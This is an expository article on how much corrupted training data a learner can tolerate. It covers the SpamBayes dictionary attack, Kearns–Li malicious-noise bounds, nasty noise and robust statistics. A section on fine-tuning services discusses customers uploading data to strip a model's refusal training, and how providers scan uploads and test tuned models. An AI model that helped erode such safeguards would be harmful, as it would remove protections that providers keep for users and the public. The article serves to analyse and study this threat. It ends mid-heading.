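# Learning-theory limits on corrupted training data, and attackers who supply the whole fine-tuning set

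## Two attackers: one who controls some of the training data and one who supplies all of it

Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. Statisticians and learning theorists have spent decades working out how much corrupt data a learning procedure can tolerate before its results become worthless. They usually express this limit as a percentage of the training examples. Such a limit suits an attacker who slips bad examples in among good ones. It is much less clear what it means for a newer arrangement, in which a company lets customers train its language model further on a file they wrote themselves, because the customer controls 100% of the examples in that file.

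A *training example* is a single item that a system learns from. For a spam filter, it is an email labelled as spam or legitimate. For a chatbot, it is a prompt and the reply that the model ought to give. The *learner* is the procedure that turns these examples into a model, which then sorts new mail or answers new prompts. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes supervised learning, the usual version, as a search through a large set of possible rules for the one that makes the smallest total error on the labelled examples. The *target* is the true rule or distribution behind the data. The learner aims to capture it, and an attacker cannot change it. A spam filter's target is the real division between mail its user wants and mail they don't. The *error rate* is how often the model gets new cases from the target wrong.

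The learner searches using only the examples, without seeing the target directly. The method therefore depends on what Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, the assumption that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. If that holds, a rule that does well on the examples will probably do well later. An attacker who can influence the training data can make this assumption false. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call learning under a broken stationarity assumption the crux of the security problem. The *contamination fraction* measures how far the data departs from this assumption, as the share of the training data that an attacker controls or that does not come from the target.

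### The spammer

The team's worked example was SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, the original 2008 study by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. A spammer can add to that training set just by sending email. The study placed two limits on the spammer, who could write any message body but not the headers, and whose attack messages were all labelled "spam" in training.

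SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. The score is the share of spam messages that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain the word. A word that appears only in spam scores 1, and a word equally common in both kinds of mail scores 0.5. A smoothing step then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. To judge a new message, the filter combines the scores furthest from 0.5 into one number. It passes the message as legitimate at 0.15 or below, files it as spam above 0.9, and marks anything in between "unsure".

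The *dictionary attack* exploits this scoring rule. The spammer sends messages that contain an entire dictionary, and the organisation correctly trains on them as spam, which makes every word in the dictionary a little more suspicious.

An example shows why a few messages can have a large effect. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a fairly rare word appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Before smoothing, its score is 0.09, which suggests that a message containing it is legitimate. After 101 dictionary messages are added, the word appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 200 spam messages also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.13. The damage therefore falls mostly on rarer words, and ordinary mail contains many of them, such as names,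 places and jargon.

Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. They tried contamination fractions of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent, and three word lists: a standard English dictionary (Aspell, about 98,000 words), the 90,000 most frequent words in a set of Usenet posts, and an idealised list of every possible word, which no real spammer could send. At 1 per cent contamination (101 attack messages), all three lists damaged the filter so badly that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The idealised attack soon made the filter treat all legitimate mail as spam.

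For smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again at 1 per cent contamination, Barreno and colleagues report what became of the legitimate mail:

| Attack | Passed as legitimate | Filed as spam | Marked unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 83% | 12% |

When roughly ten messages in a thousand were attack emails containing only a list of words, the filter stopped delivering a third to a half of the user's legitimate mail normally. This loss includes legitimate messages marked "unsure", which Nelson and colleagues point out are nearly as much trouble as those filed as spam, because the user has to go and look for them.

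The figure of 1 per cent counts messages, and dictionary messages are very long. The 2008 study reports that at 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. This spammer sent a tiny share of the messages but supplied most of the words, so a contamination fraction means little unless its unit is stated.

The team also built a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, the defender trains the filter with and without that message and compares the two versions on a test set of mail with known labels. If the message makes the filter noticeably worse, the defender throws it out. This caught every dictionary message and brought the share of legitimate mail that got through back to 95 per cent, but it caught at most a quarter of the messages aimed at one particular future email. The defence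 relied on a test set drawn from the part of the inbox that the spammer had not written. A spammer who had written the whole inbox would also have written the test set, leaving the defender no independent mail to test the filter on.

### How the early framework treated the fraction

Barreno and colleagues describe an attack on training as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, the attacker chooses how to produce some of the training data, and the outcome for each side depends on the trained learner's mistakes on new data. How much the attacker can do depends on the rules of the game. Their 2010 paper names the fraction of the training data under the attacker's control as "an important limitation to consider", along with the kind of control. It cites a theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, roughly, a learner cannot in general tolerate a fraction of malicious training data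 much larger than its target error rate.

In the extreme case, where the attacker has arbitrary control over all of the training data, the paper says "it is difficult to see how the learner can learn anything useful". It allows one exception, a family of methods that weigh the advice of several predictors over many rounds and can at least make the attacker's job harder. The paper then returns to what it calls intermediate cases, which include the SpamBayes experiments.

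Stopping there was sensible for a spam filter, because a filter trained only on a spammer's messages has no information about what its user wants to read. The 2006 paper had already advised that as the adversary's control grows, the learner does best to ignore data that might be tainted. When the adversary controls all the data, that means ignoring all of it, which an organisation can do by switching the filter off. A business that sells training on data its customers supply would have to close to follow the same advice.

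### The customer

Such businesses now exist, and they start from a model that has already done most of its learning. A language-model company first trains a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Training the model to decline requests is called *refusal training*. Here, the *base model* is the model a customer starts with, after all of this training, including refusal training. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the base model on a new and usually much smaller data set. Unlike a cleverly worded prompt, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and leaves attacks that work through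 prompts alone out of its survey.

In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the data and the *provider* runs the training, either on its own base model or on one that another company has released. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the process as of May 2026. The customer writes a file of at least 10 example conversations, up to 512 megabytes, uploads it, picks a base model and starts the job. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 good examples and says that hundreds or thousands work better. The customer can also choose how many times training passes over the file and how large the training steps are, and can mark individual replies for training to skip. Microsoft then trains the model, which takes minutes to hours, and hosts the result for an hourly fee. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, in its July 2026 version, describes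 almost the same steps and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.

OpenAI opened a self-serve fine-tuning service in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models on it. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages. It shut out organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, then on 2 July any that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Meanwhile, newer services work with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one of these services, Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, became generally available in December 2025. Its customers can fine-tune models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and can send the model test prompts during training.

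Providers keep some control. Microsoft's 2025 page *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Microsoft scans the uploaded file for harmful content before training. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks its release if too many replies are harmful. The May 2026 guide still mentions safety evaluations before a customer can deploy a model from a paused job. Microsoft also says that, for at least some of its services, only the customer can use the tuned model, the customer cannot download it, and Microsoft will not train other models on the uploaded data unless the customer asks.

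Someone who downloads open weights and trains them on their own machines faces none of these checks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who downloads or uses the weights the company makes available, including modified versions, but it is a contract, and nobody inspects the training file.

The service's customer and the holder of the weights are both *sole suppliers*, meaning that they provide every example in the fine-tuning set. They have a larger share of the data than the spammer did, and more control over it. A sole supplier writes both the prompt and the reply, whereas the spammer could not choose labels because everything the spammer sent was labeled as spam. The customer also controls some of the training settings, and the holder of the weights controls all of them, while the spammer had no control over how SpamBayes trained. Unlike the spammer,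 who was ruining someone else's filter, the customer is ordering a model for their own use.

### Two questions about the sole supplier

It is unclear what, if anything, bounds on the fraction of corrupted data imply about a party who supplies all of it. In the theory, learning fails once the corrupted fraction passes some threshold, and 100 per cent is above every threshold. But an insurance firm that uploads a thousand of its own support conversations has also supplied every example, and it will probably get a useful model back. If the contamination fraction means the share of the data that one outside party controls, it is the same for the honest firm and a malicious customer. The learner also starts from a base model trained on a vast amount of data the customer never touched, whereas the spam filter started from nothing.

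It is also unclear whether a sole supplier of training data is "poisoning" anything, or just teaching the model something its provider does not want it to learn. Most people would readily use the word for what the spammer does. The filter's owner wants the filter to match a target, and the spammer drags it away. When a customer uploads a file to strip out a model's refusals, and the model learns exactly what the file was designed to teach, it is harder to say what has gone wrong with the learning. Li and colleagues treat slipping samples into another party's data and uploading data through a service as two entry points for a "fine-tuning attack", which they define by whether the model ends up outside its expected safety boundaries. In the customer's case, those expectations are the provider's, and the provider wrote none of the file.

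## Malicious noise: how much corrupted data any learner can survive

The dictionary attack exploited a weakness in SpamBayes, and a better filter might have withstood it. The theorem that Barreno and colleagues cited applies to every possible learner. Kearns and Li proved it in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, starting from a precise definition of successful learning.

### Learning from honest examples

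Leslie Valiant proposed that definition in 1984, and computer scientists call it *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Suppose the learner must sort items into two kinds, such as spam and legitimate mail. It is given only examples and a class of candidate rules that contains the correct rule, called the *target*. One simple class consists of the *monomials*, rules that flag an item if it has certain features and lacks certain others. Each example is an item drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with the label that the target gives it. After a number of examples, the learner outputs a rule, called the *hypothesis*, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new item from the same distribution.

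A PAC learner takes two numbers as inputs, ε for accuracy and δ for confidence. For every target in the class and every distribution of items, it must have probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis with error below ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 19 runs in 20 should produce a hypothesis that classifies more than 90 per cent of new mail correctly.

Both kinds of slack are necessary, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. A learner cannot be expected to reach zero error, because some items are so rare that they may never appear in training, or to succeed every time, because it may happen to draw an unrepresentative sample. Servedio also defends the stationarity assumption by noting that an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah may find that knowledge useless in a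 rain forest.

### An adversary with a share of the examples

Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) introduced malicious noise. Each time the learner asks for an example, it receives a correctly labeled one from the target distribution with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary supplies any item with any label. The adversary knows the target, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The number η is the *noise rate*, and in a large sample the contamination fraction will be close to it. Huber contamination is a similar model in statistics, where data come from a mixture of a clean distribution and an arbitrary one.

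Kearns and Li were thinking partly of failing hardware when they studied malicious noise, since hardware rarely goes wrong but can then corrupt data unpredictably. PAC learning assumes nothing about the distribution of items, so they saw little sense in assuming that errors take a convenient form. Valiant had already suggested that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", and Kearns and Li worked out how low those rates must be.

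### Two targets, one set of data

Their theorem applies to any class of rules that they call *distinct*, a very weak condition. A class is distinct if it contains two rules for which there is an item both rules flag, an item neither flags, and, for each rule, an item that only it flags. For example, suppose rule A flags as spam every message that mentions a lottery, and rule B every message that mentions a pharmacy. Both rules flag message v, which mentions a lottery and a pharmacy, and neither flags message x, which mentions neither. Only A flags message u, which mentions only a lottery, and only B flags message w, which mentions only a pharmacy.

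For a distinct class, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1+ε), however much data or computing time it has. At ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.0909.

In Kearns and Li's version of the model, the learner draws on two sources, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, both with noise rate η. The hypothesis must misclassify less than ε of each kind of mail. The proof starts by choosing difficult distributions. If rule A is the target, real spam is 90 per cent v and 10 per cent u, and legitimate mail is 90 per cent x and 10 per cent w. If rule B is the target, u and w swap, so spam is 10 per cent w and legitimate mail is 10 per cent u.

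The adversary then plants whatever the other rule would have produced. When A is the target, the adversary puts copies of w into the spam source and copies of u into the legitimate source. When B is the target, the adversary puts u into the spam and w into the legitimate mail. With a noise rate of 0.0909, an honest u reaches the learner from the spam source with probability 0.9091 × 0.1, which is also 0.0909. The spam source therefore behaves as follows:

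| Message labelled spam | Probability if A is the target | Probability if B is the target |
|---|---|---|
| u (lottery only) | 0.0909, honest | 0.0909, planted |
| v (both) | 0.8182, honest | 0.8182, honest |
| w (pharmacy only) | 0.0909, planted | 0.0909, honest |

The two columns of numbers are the same. The same is true for the source of legitimate mail, with x in place of v. Whichever rule is true, the learner receives the same messages with the same labels at the same rates, so a bigger sample lets it estimate those rates more precisely but doesn't help it tell which rule is true.

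A hypothesis succeeds only if it matches the target on all four messages, because getting even one wrong gives it an error of at least 10 per cent on spam or on legitimate mail. No hypothesis can match both A and B, because they disagree about u and w. A learner that succeeds 95 per cent of the time when A is the target must therefore fail at least 95 per cent of the time when B is.

In general, the genuine rare message arrives at rate (1−η)ε and the planted one at rate η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1+ε). An adversary with a higher noise rate can use the same strategy by passing on genuine examples in place of the surplus planted ones. Kearns and Li named this technique the *method of induced distributions*. An induced distribution is the distribution of examples the learner receives after the adversary has mixed in the planted ones.

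*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a shorter version with one source and two items. The two candidate rules agree on a common item and disagree on a rare one, which has probability ε. The adversary sends the rare item with the wrong label often enough that it arrives with each label equally often. At ε = 0.1, the correctly and incorrectly labeled copies each appear at a rate of 0.0909, and the threshold is the same as before.

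The more accurate a learner must be, the less malicious noise it can survive. The limit is about 9 per cent for a learner that must be 90 per cent accurate, and just under 1 per cent for one that must be 99 per cent accurate.

### Why random mistakes do less harm

These limits are low because the adversary can concentrate all the corrupted examples where clean examples are scarcest. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied a milder kind of noise, which flips each label with probability η but leaves the items unchanged. Under this noise, learning remains possible for any η below one half.

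Diochnos shows why with a short calculation. A hypothesis with true error r disagrees with a noisy label when the label is correct and the hypothesis is wrong, or when the label is wrong and the hypothesis is right. Adding the two probabilities gives η + r(1−2η). At a noise rate η of 40 per cent, the target itself disagrees with 40 per cent of the labels, and a hypothesis with 10 per cent error disagrees with 42 per cent. The gap is only 2 percentage points, so telling the two apart takes more data. In the bound Diochnos proves, the sample size grows as 1/(1−2η)², which is a factor of 25 at this noise rate.

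Diochnos finds that if examples are selected at random and an adversary then decides whether to flip each selected label, the learner needs no more data than under random flipping. The threshold for malicious noise is low because the adversary can choose the item as well as the label.

### Hypotheses that toss coins

In versions of the model that let the hypothesis answer at random, the limit is 2ε/(1+2ε), nearly twice as high. In the lottery and pharmacy example, consider a hypothesis that flags v, passes x and tosses a fair coin for u and w. It gets 5 per cent of the spam and 5 per cent of the legitimate mail wrong, whichever rule is true. To raise those errors back to 10 per cent, the adversary needs a distribution in which u and w are twice as common and enough planted copies to match, which takes a noise rate of 0.2/1.2, or 16.7 per cent. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also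 hold for coin-tossing hypotheses, but the exact constant in this theorem does not.

Whether a learner can reach the higher limit remained an open question for decades. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, reached it only with a sample larger than the number of possible items, which amounts to memorising everything. With a realistic sample, they could cut the error to 6/7 of what a hypothesis with definite answers can guarantee, while the best possible ratio was 1/2. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, achieved 1/2 with a sample proportional in size to the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how rich a class of rules is.

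Blanc also found that the coin tosses help mostly when items recur. If no single item has much probability, one can toss the coin once for each item, fix the results, and get a hypothesis that gives definite answers with nearly the same error. The adversary's advantage over definite answers therefore depends on some item recurring often.

### What learners can achieve

Below the threshold, a learner can succeed by picking the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training examples. Kearns and Li proved this for noise rates below ε/4. If ε = 0.1 and the noise rate is just under 2.5 per cent, the target disagrees with at most about 2.5 per cent of a large sample, because only planted examples can contradict it. A hypothesis with 10 per cent error disagrees with at least 9.75 per cent, even if it agrees with every planted example, so with enough data the learner can tell the two apart. For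 monomials over 20 features, of which there are about 3.5 billion, their formula gives a sample size of roughly 6,200 positive and 6,200 negative examples at δ = 0.05.

The same strategy works almost up to the threshold. The hypothesis it picks disagrees with no more examples than the target does, which is at most a fraction η of the sample. In the worst case, all those disagreements fall on honest examples, which make up 1−η of the sample. The error on honest data is then at most η/(1−η), plus a small sampling error. Setting η/(1−η) equal to ε gives η = ε/(1+ε), exactly the rate at which the adversary wins, so the theorem's bound cannot be improved for hypotheses that give definite answers.

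At the 1 per cent contamination that wrecked SpamBayes, the bound η/(1−η) is 1.01 per cent. The comparison is loose because the bound assumes that some rule in the class fits honest mail perfectly, which isn't true of real mail. Still, it suggests that the dictionary attack worked more because of how SpamBayes scores words than because of any unavoidable limit. A learner that counts disagreements by message would give a dictionary-length email the same weight as any other.

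But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take a lot of computing time, because it may mean trying all 3.5 billion monomials. Kearns and Li showed that an efficient algorithm that learned monomials, output monomials and tolerated noise rates close to the threshold would also improve on the best known approximations for *set cover*, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the available sets as possible. Researchers have long struggled to improve those approximations.

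They found a general way to make an efficient learner somewhat tolerant of malicious noise. If the learner needs s honest examples, the method runs it repeatedly on fresh samples of that size, tests each resulting hypothesis on further noisy data, and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. At a noise rate of (ln s)/s, roughly one run in s draws a sample with no planted examples, and one such run is enough. For s = 1,000, this rate is about 0.7 per cent, up to a constant factor. Since s usually grows with the number of features, the method tolerates less noise on larger problems.

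Some classes escape this, including *symmetric functions*, which depend only on how many features an item has, not which ones. An efficient learner can tally the labels seen for each possible count and predict the majority label, and Kearns and Li proved that this method tolerates noise rates up to ε/8. It needs both positive and negative examples. A learner that receives only positive examples cannot reliably tolerate even a rate of ε/(n−1), where n is the number of features. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.25 per cent for the learner that receives both.

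### An adversary who picks which examples to replace

Under malicious noise, chance determines which examples the adversary may replace. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz removed that restriction in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999). Their *nasty* adversary sees the whole honest sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, up to a number that averages a fraction η of the total. The SpamBayes spammer could add mail but could not delete or rewrite anyone else's, so malicious noise fits that attack better. Someone with write access to a stored data set would be a nasty adversary. Diochnos reserves "poisoning" for attackers who have a budget and choose their targets, and uses "noise" when chance determines what can be corrupted.

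The extra power roughly doubles the error that the learner cannot avoid. Suppose two candidate rules differ only on one item, which appears with probability 2η. The nasty adversary relabels half the copies of that item, so the learner cannot tell which rule is true. If the learner chooses the wrong one, its error is 2η. A malicious adversary cannot do this, because most honest copies of the item survive and it would have to plant an equal number of false ones.

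The table below gives the smallest error that a learner can guarantee in each case, apart from an excess that more data can make as small as one likes. For hypotheses with definite answers, the malicious limit comes from Kearns and Li and the nasty one from Bshouty and colleagues. Blanc settled the limits for hypotheses that toss coins. The percentages give the noise rate at which 10 per cent error stops being achievable:

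| Adversary | Definite answers | Coin tosses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1−η): 9.1% | ½·η/(1−η): 16.7% |
| Nasty, unknown distribution | 2η: 5% | 1.5η: 6.7% |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η: 5% | η: 10% |

With unlimited computing time, then, the two adversaries differ only by a modest constant. Whether they differ more for efficient learners was unclear until a 2025 comparison, since revised as Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*. They don't if the learner must cope with every distribution. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class under malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient algorithm can also learn it under nasty noise at the same rate, with an increase in error of about η.

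If the learner needs to handle only one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any chosen factor, such as a thousand or a million, Blanc and colleagues built a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate. Under nasty noise at that rate divided by the factor, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51 per cent accuracy. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

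This class is artificial, built from cryptographic parts for the purpose, so it is weak evidence about ordinary problems. The paper also studies algorithms whose output does not change when someone adds the same item twice, once with each label. Many natural methods behave this way. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, it also tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. An algorithm that uses these contradictory pairs can benefit from them, because each pair proves that the adversary supplied at least one of its two examples.

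### What assumptions about the data buy

The threshold of ε/(1+ε) applies to a learner that must work for every distribution. The proof relies on a contrived distribution with a rare item about which no other item gives any evidence. Real data may not look like that, and assumptions that rule it out can raise the tolerable noise rate.

Researchers have tested this mostly on *halfspaces*, rules that add up weighted features and check whether the total is positive. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2025) traces the progress. With no assumptions, Kearns and Li's efficient algorithm tolerates a noise rate proportional to ε/d, where d is the number of features. At ε = 0.1 and 10,000 features, that is roughly 0.001 per cent. If the items follow a *log-concave* distribution of a standard shape, a family that includes the bell curve, later algorithms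 tolerate a rate proportional to ε, regardless of the number of features. Other work assumes a *margin*, a minimum distance between honest items and the boundary separating the two kinds.

Shen combined the two assumptions and proved that an efficient algorithm can tolerate a fixed noise rate, regardless of the target accuracy. The algorithm first weights the examples to bound their weighted spread, which limits the influence of planted examples in any direction. It then fits a halfspace to the weighted data. The distribution guarantees that nearly any new item has plenty of honest examples at a similar distance from the boundary. These outweigh the planted examples, so the adversary no longer has the rare, isolated item that the Kearns–Li attack needs.

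The fixed rate in Shen's theorem is 1/2³², or about one bad example in 4.3 billion. Kearns and Li's threshold is higher than that unless the target error is below about one in 4.3 billion. Shen made little effort to raise the rate, though the method cannot bring it close to one half. The theorem still matters because it shows that the link between accuracy and tolerable noise does not hold for every kind of data.

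Uncorrupted data can help even without labels. The last row of the table above assumes the learner knows the distribution of items, but Blanc shows that a large enough set of uncorrupted, unlabelled items can replace that knowledge. Such a set lowers the best achievable error under nasty noise from 1.5η to η.

### Premises of the definition

All these results assume a noise rate below one half. Kearns and Li include this in their definition because at one half the labels amount to fair coin tosses, from which no algorithm could learn. The guarantees also become useless at that rate. When η = 1/2, the guarantee η/(1−η) equals 1, which allows a hypothesis that is wrong about everything. The coin-tossing version equals 1/2, which anyone can achieve by guessing.

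The target is also fixed before the first example arrives. A learner has to cope with every target in the class, but each run has a single true rule, which the adversary knows and cannot change. The adversary in the proof wins by making the data fit A and B equally well, even though one of them is false.

Success means low error on honest data. Kearns and Li stress that they are not asking the learner to "fit the noise". If rule A is the target, a hypothesis that flags u, v and w agrees with every message from the corrupted spam source, including the planted ones, but fails because w makes up 10 per cent of legitimate mail. Blanc draws the same distinction for an adversary who changes only labels. A learner that minimises disagreements has an error of about η against the corrupted labels, but no learner that gives definite answers can guarantee an error below 2η against the target.

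## Robust statistics below and above one half

Kearns and Li considered only noise rates below one half. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay useful when some of the data is bad, has the same barrier at one half. The barrier is easier to see there because the task is simpler. The statistician only wants to find the centre of a set of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in this field have also worked out what a learner can still do when most of the data is bad.

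### Two models of contamination

Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contaminated data in 1964. Each observation comes from the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the clean target distribution and Q can be any distribution. Statisticians write ε for the contamination fraction where learning theorists write η, so from here on ε no longer means the accuracy a PAC learner aims for.

Statisticians cannot work out the contamination fraction ε from the data alone, as Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*. A sample with 10 per cent contamination from Q has exactly the same distribution as one with 20 per cent contamination from a source that is half Q and half P, so the statistician has to assume a value for ε.

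Huber's adversary chooses Q without seeing the sample and can only add bad points. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a stronger adversary, which inspects all n clean observations and replaces up to εn of them with any points it likes. This adversary corresponds to the nasty-noise adversary in learning theory, while Huber's is closer to malicious noise.

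### Why more data does not remove the error

A statistician can estimate a mean as accurately as they like by collecting more data, unless some of the data is contaminated. In that case some error remains however much they collect, for much the same reason that the lottery and pharmacy rules were impossible to tell apart.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the clean data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 0.28. In each case, the adversary adds points wherever the curve centred on the other value is higher. The contaminated data then have the same distribution in both cases, so the statistician can't tell which mean is the true one, even from a billion points. The best answer is 0.14, which is wrong by 0.14 either way.

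The adversary can make any two clean distributions indistinguishable if their *total variation distance* is at most ε/(1−ε). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Chen, Gao and Ren use this condition to derive lower bounds on error. At ε = 0.1, the maximum distance is 0.111, the distance between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.28 apart.

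Adrover and Ruiz (2025) recount in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* that, for normal data in d dimensions with a fraction ε contaminated, the smallest squared error a statistician can guarantee from n observations is of the order d/n + ε². More data shrinks d/n but not ε². In one dimension with 10 per cent contamination, the two terms are equal at 100 observations, and collecting many more brings little benefit.

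The remaining error is larger when the statistician knows less about the clean data. If they know only that its standard deviation is at most σ, the best possible error is of order σ√ε, which is 0.1σ when ε = 0.01. A clean distribution could have 1 per cent of its points 10σ away from the rest, and those points would move its mean by 0.1σ. A statistician who finds such a group cannot tell whether it is clean data or came from the adversary. Normal distributions have almost no points that far out, so a statistician who knows that the clean data is normal can achieve an error of order ε.

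### The breakdown point

These errors are small when ε is small. The *breakdown point* is the smallest contamination fraction at which an adversary can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Frank Hampel introduced the idea around 1970, and David Donoho and Huber later gave a finite-sample version.

The ordinary mean has the lowest possible breakdown point. If an adversary replaces one of a thousand values with a large number x, the mean moves by roughly x/1000, and the adversary can make x as large as they like. One bad point can move the mean arbitrarily far in a sample of any size n, so the breakdown point is 1/n.

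The median, the value with half the data on each side, is much harder to move. Suppose the clean data is standard normal and Huber's adversary places all its points far to the right. Half of all the data lies to the left of the median m, and all of that half is clean. If Φ(m) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below m, then (1−ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, so Φ(m) = 1/(2(1−ε)).

An adversary who can replace points does more damage by removing clean points from the left and adding bad ones on the right. The equation is then Φ(m) = 1/2 + ε. Both formulas follow from the bounds that Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *When does the Tukey Median work?*, prove for one dimension. The table shows how far the median moves, in standard deviations:

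| Contamination fraction | Adversary adds points | Adversary replaces points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |
| 50% | no limit | no limit |

The median's shift of 0.14 at 10 per cent contamination equals the unavoidable error in the example with two means, because two normal curves are exactly at the critical distance ε/(1−ε) when half the gap between their means equals the shift in the median. Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case error of any estimate that moves along with the data when every value shifts by the same amount.

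Estimators with this property can never have a breakdown point above one half. Without it, the bound can fail. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 7 is useless, but its breakdown point is 100 per cent because no adversary can move it.

The median degrades gradually as ε approaches one half. At 49.9 per cent contamination it has moved by only 2.88 standard deviations. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the median's error by a multiple of √log(1/(1−2ε)), which grows without limit but very slowly. An estimate can therefore be badly wrong well before it breaks down. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) propose measuring instead the share of the data an adversary must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. Moving the median of a large normal sample by one standard deviation requires changing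 about 34 per cent of the data.

### Many dimensions

Modern data sets record thousands of features for each item, and the simplest extension of the median, which takes the median of each feature separately, does badly on them. If the adversary places 10 per cent of the data far out in every feature, each median moves by 0.14 standard deviations. With 10,000 features, the total error is 0.14 × √10,000, or about 14 standard deviations.

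Throwing out suspicious points does not solve the problem either. A clean point from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions typically lies about 100 units from the centre, so a bad point at that distance looks ordinary. If the adversary places a tenth of the data 100 units out in the same direction, the mean moves by 10 units.

John Tukey's version of the median scores each candidate centre by the smallest share of the data that any slice through that point leaves on one side. The Tukey median is the point with the highest score. For normal data, its error is of order ε whatever the number of dimensions, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected.

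It also breaks down before corruption reaches one half. Suppose the clean data is spread evenly through a ball and a third of all the data sits at one distant point. Any slice through the distant point has at least a third of the data on each side, counting the point itself. Any point inside the ball has a slice that leaves half the ball, also a third of the data, on the side away from the distant point. The distant point therefore ties for the most central place, wherever the adversary puts it. Zhu and colleagues showed that an adversary who can also remove points needs only a quarter of the data in three or more dimensions. They also found another estimator that reaches one half for the same symmetric distributions.

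In 2016 two research groups found the first efficient estimators that stay accurate in many dimensions. One group, which included Diakonikolas and Kane, achieved an error that does not grow with the number of dimensions d, while the other group's error grows only as √log(d). A common version of the method uses the fact that bad points that move the mean far in some direction also raise the variance in that direction. In the example with a tenth of the data 100 units away, the variance rises from 1 to about 900. The algorithm finds the direction with the highest variance, removes or reduces the weight of the points far out along it, and repeats until no direction has unusually high variance.

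*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses four versions of these methods, each of which needs one such direction per step. If the shape of the clean data's spread is known, all four reach the best possible error even when the heaviness of its tails is unknown. The guarantees hold when the algorithm may discard less than a third of the data. This limit comes from the method, since earlier work had shown that such procedures can settle on weights arbitrarily far from the best ones when the fraction is one third or more.

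Estimation is hard when the shape of the data's spread is unknown. If the clean data has bounded fourth moments, which limits how heavy its tails can be, the best possible error is of order ε^(3/4), or about 0.03 at 1 per cent contamination. The usual efficient methods achieve only √ε, or 0.1, and there is evidence that no efficient method can do much better with a realistic amount of data. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, list robust estimation among the problems where efficient algorithms fall short of the best achievable accuracy. Statisticians have paid less attention to measuring the uncertainty of a robust estimate than to producing one, according to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026).

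### Why one half is a barrier

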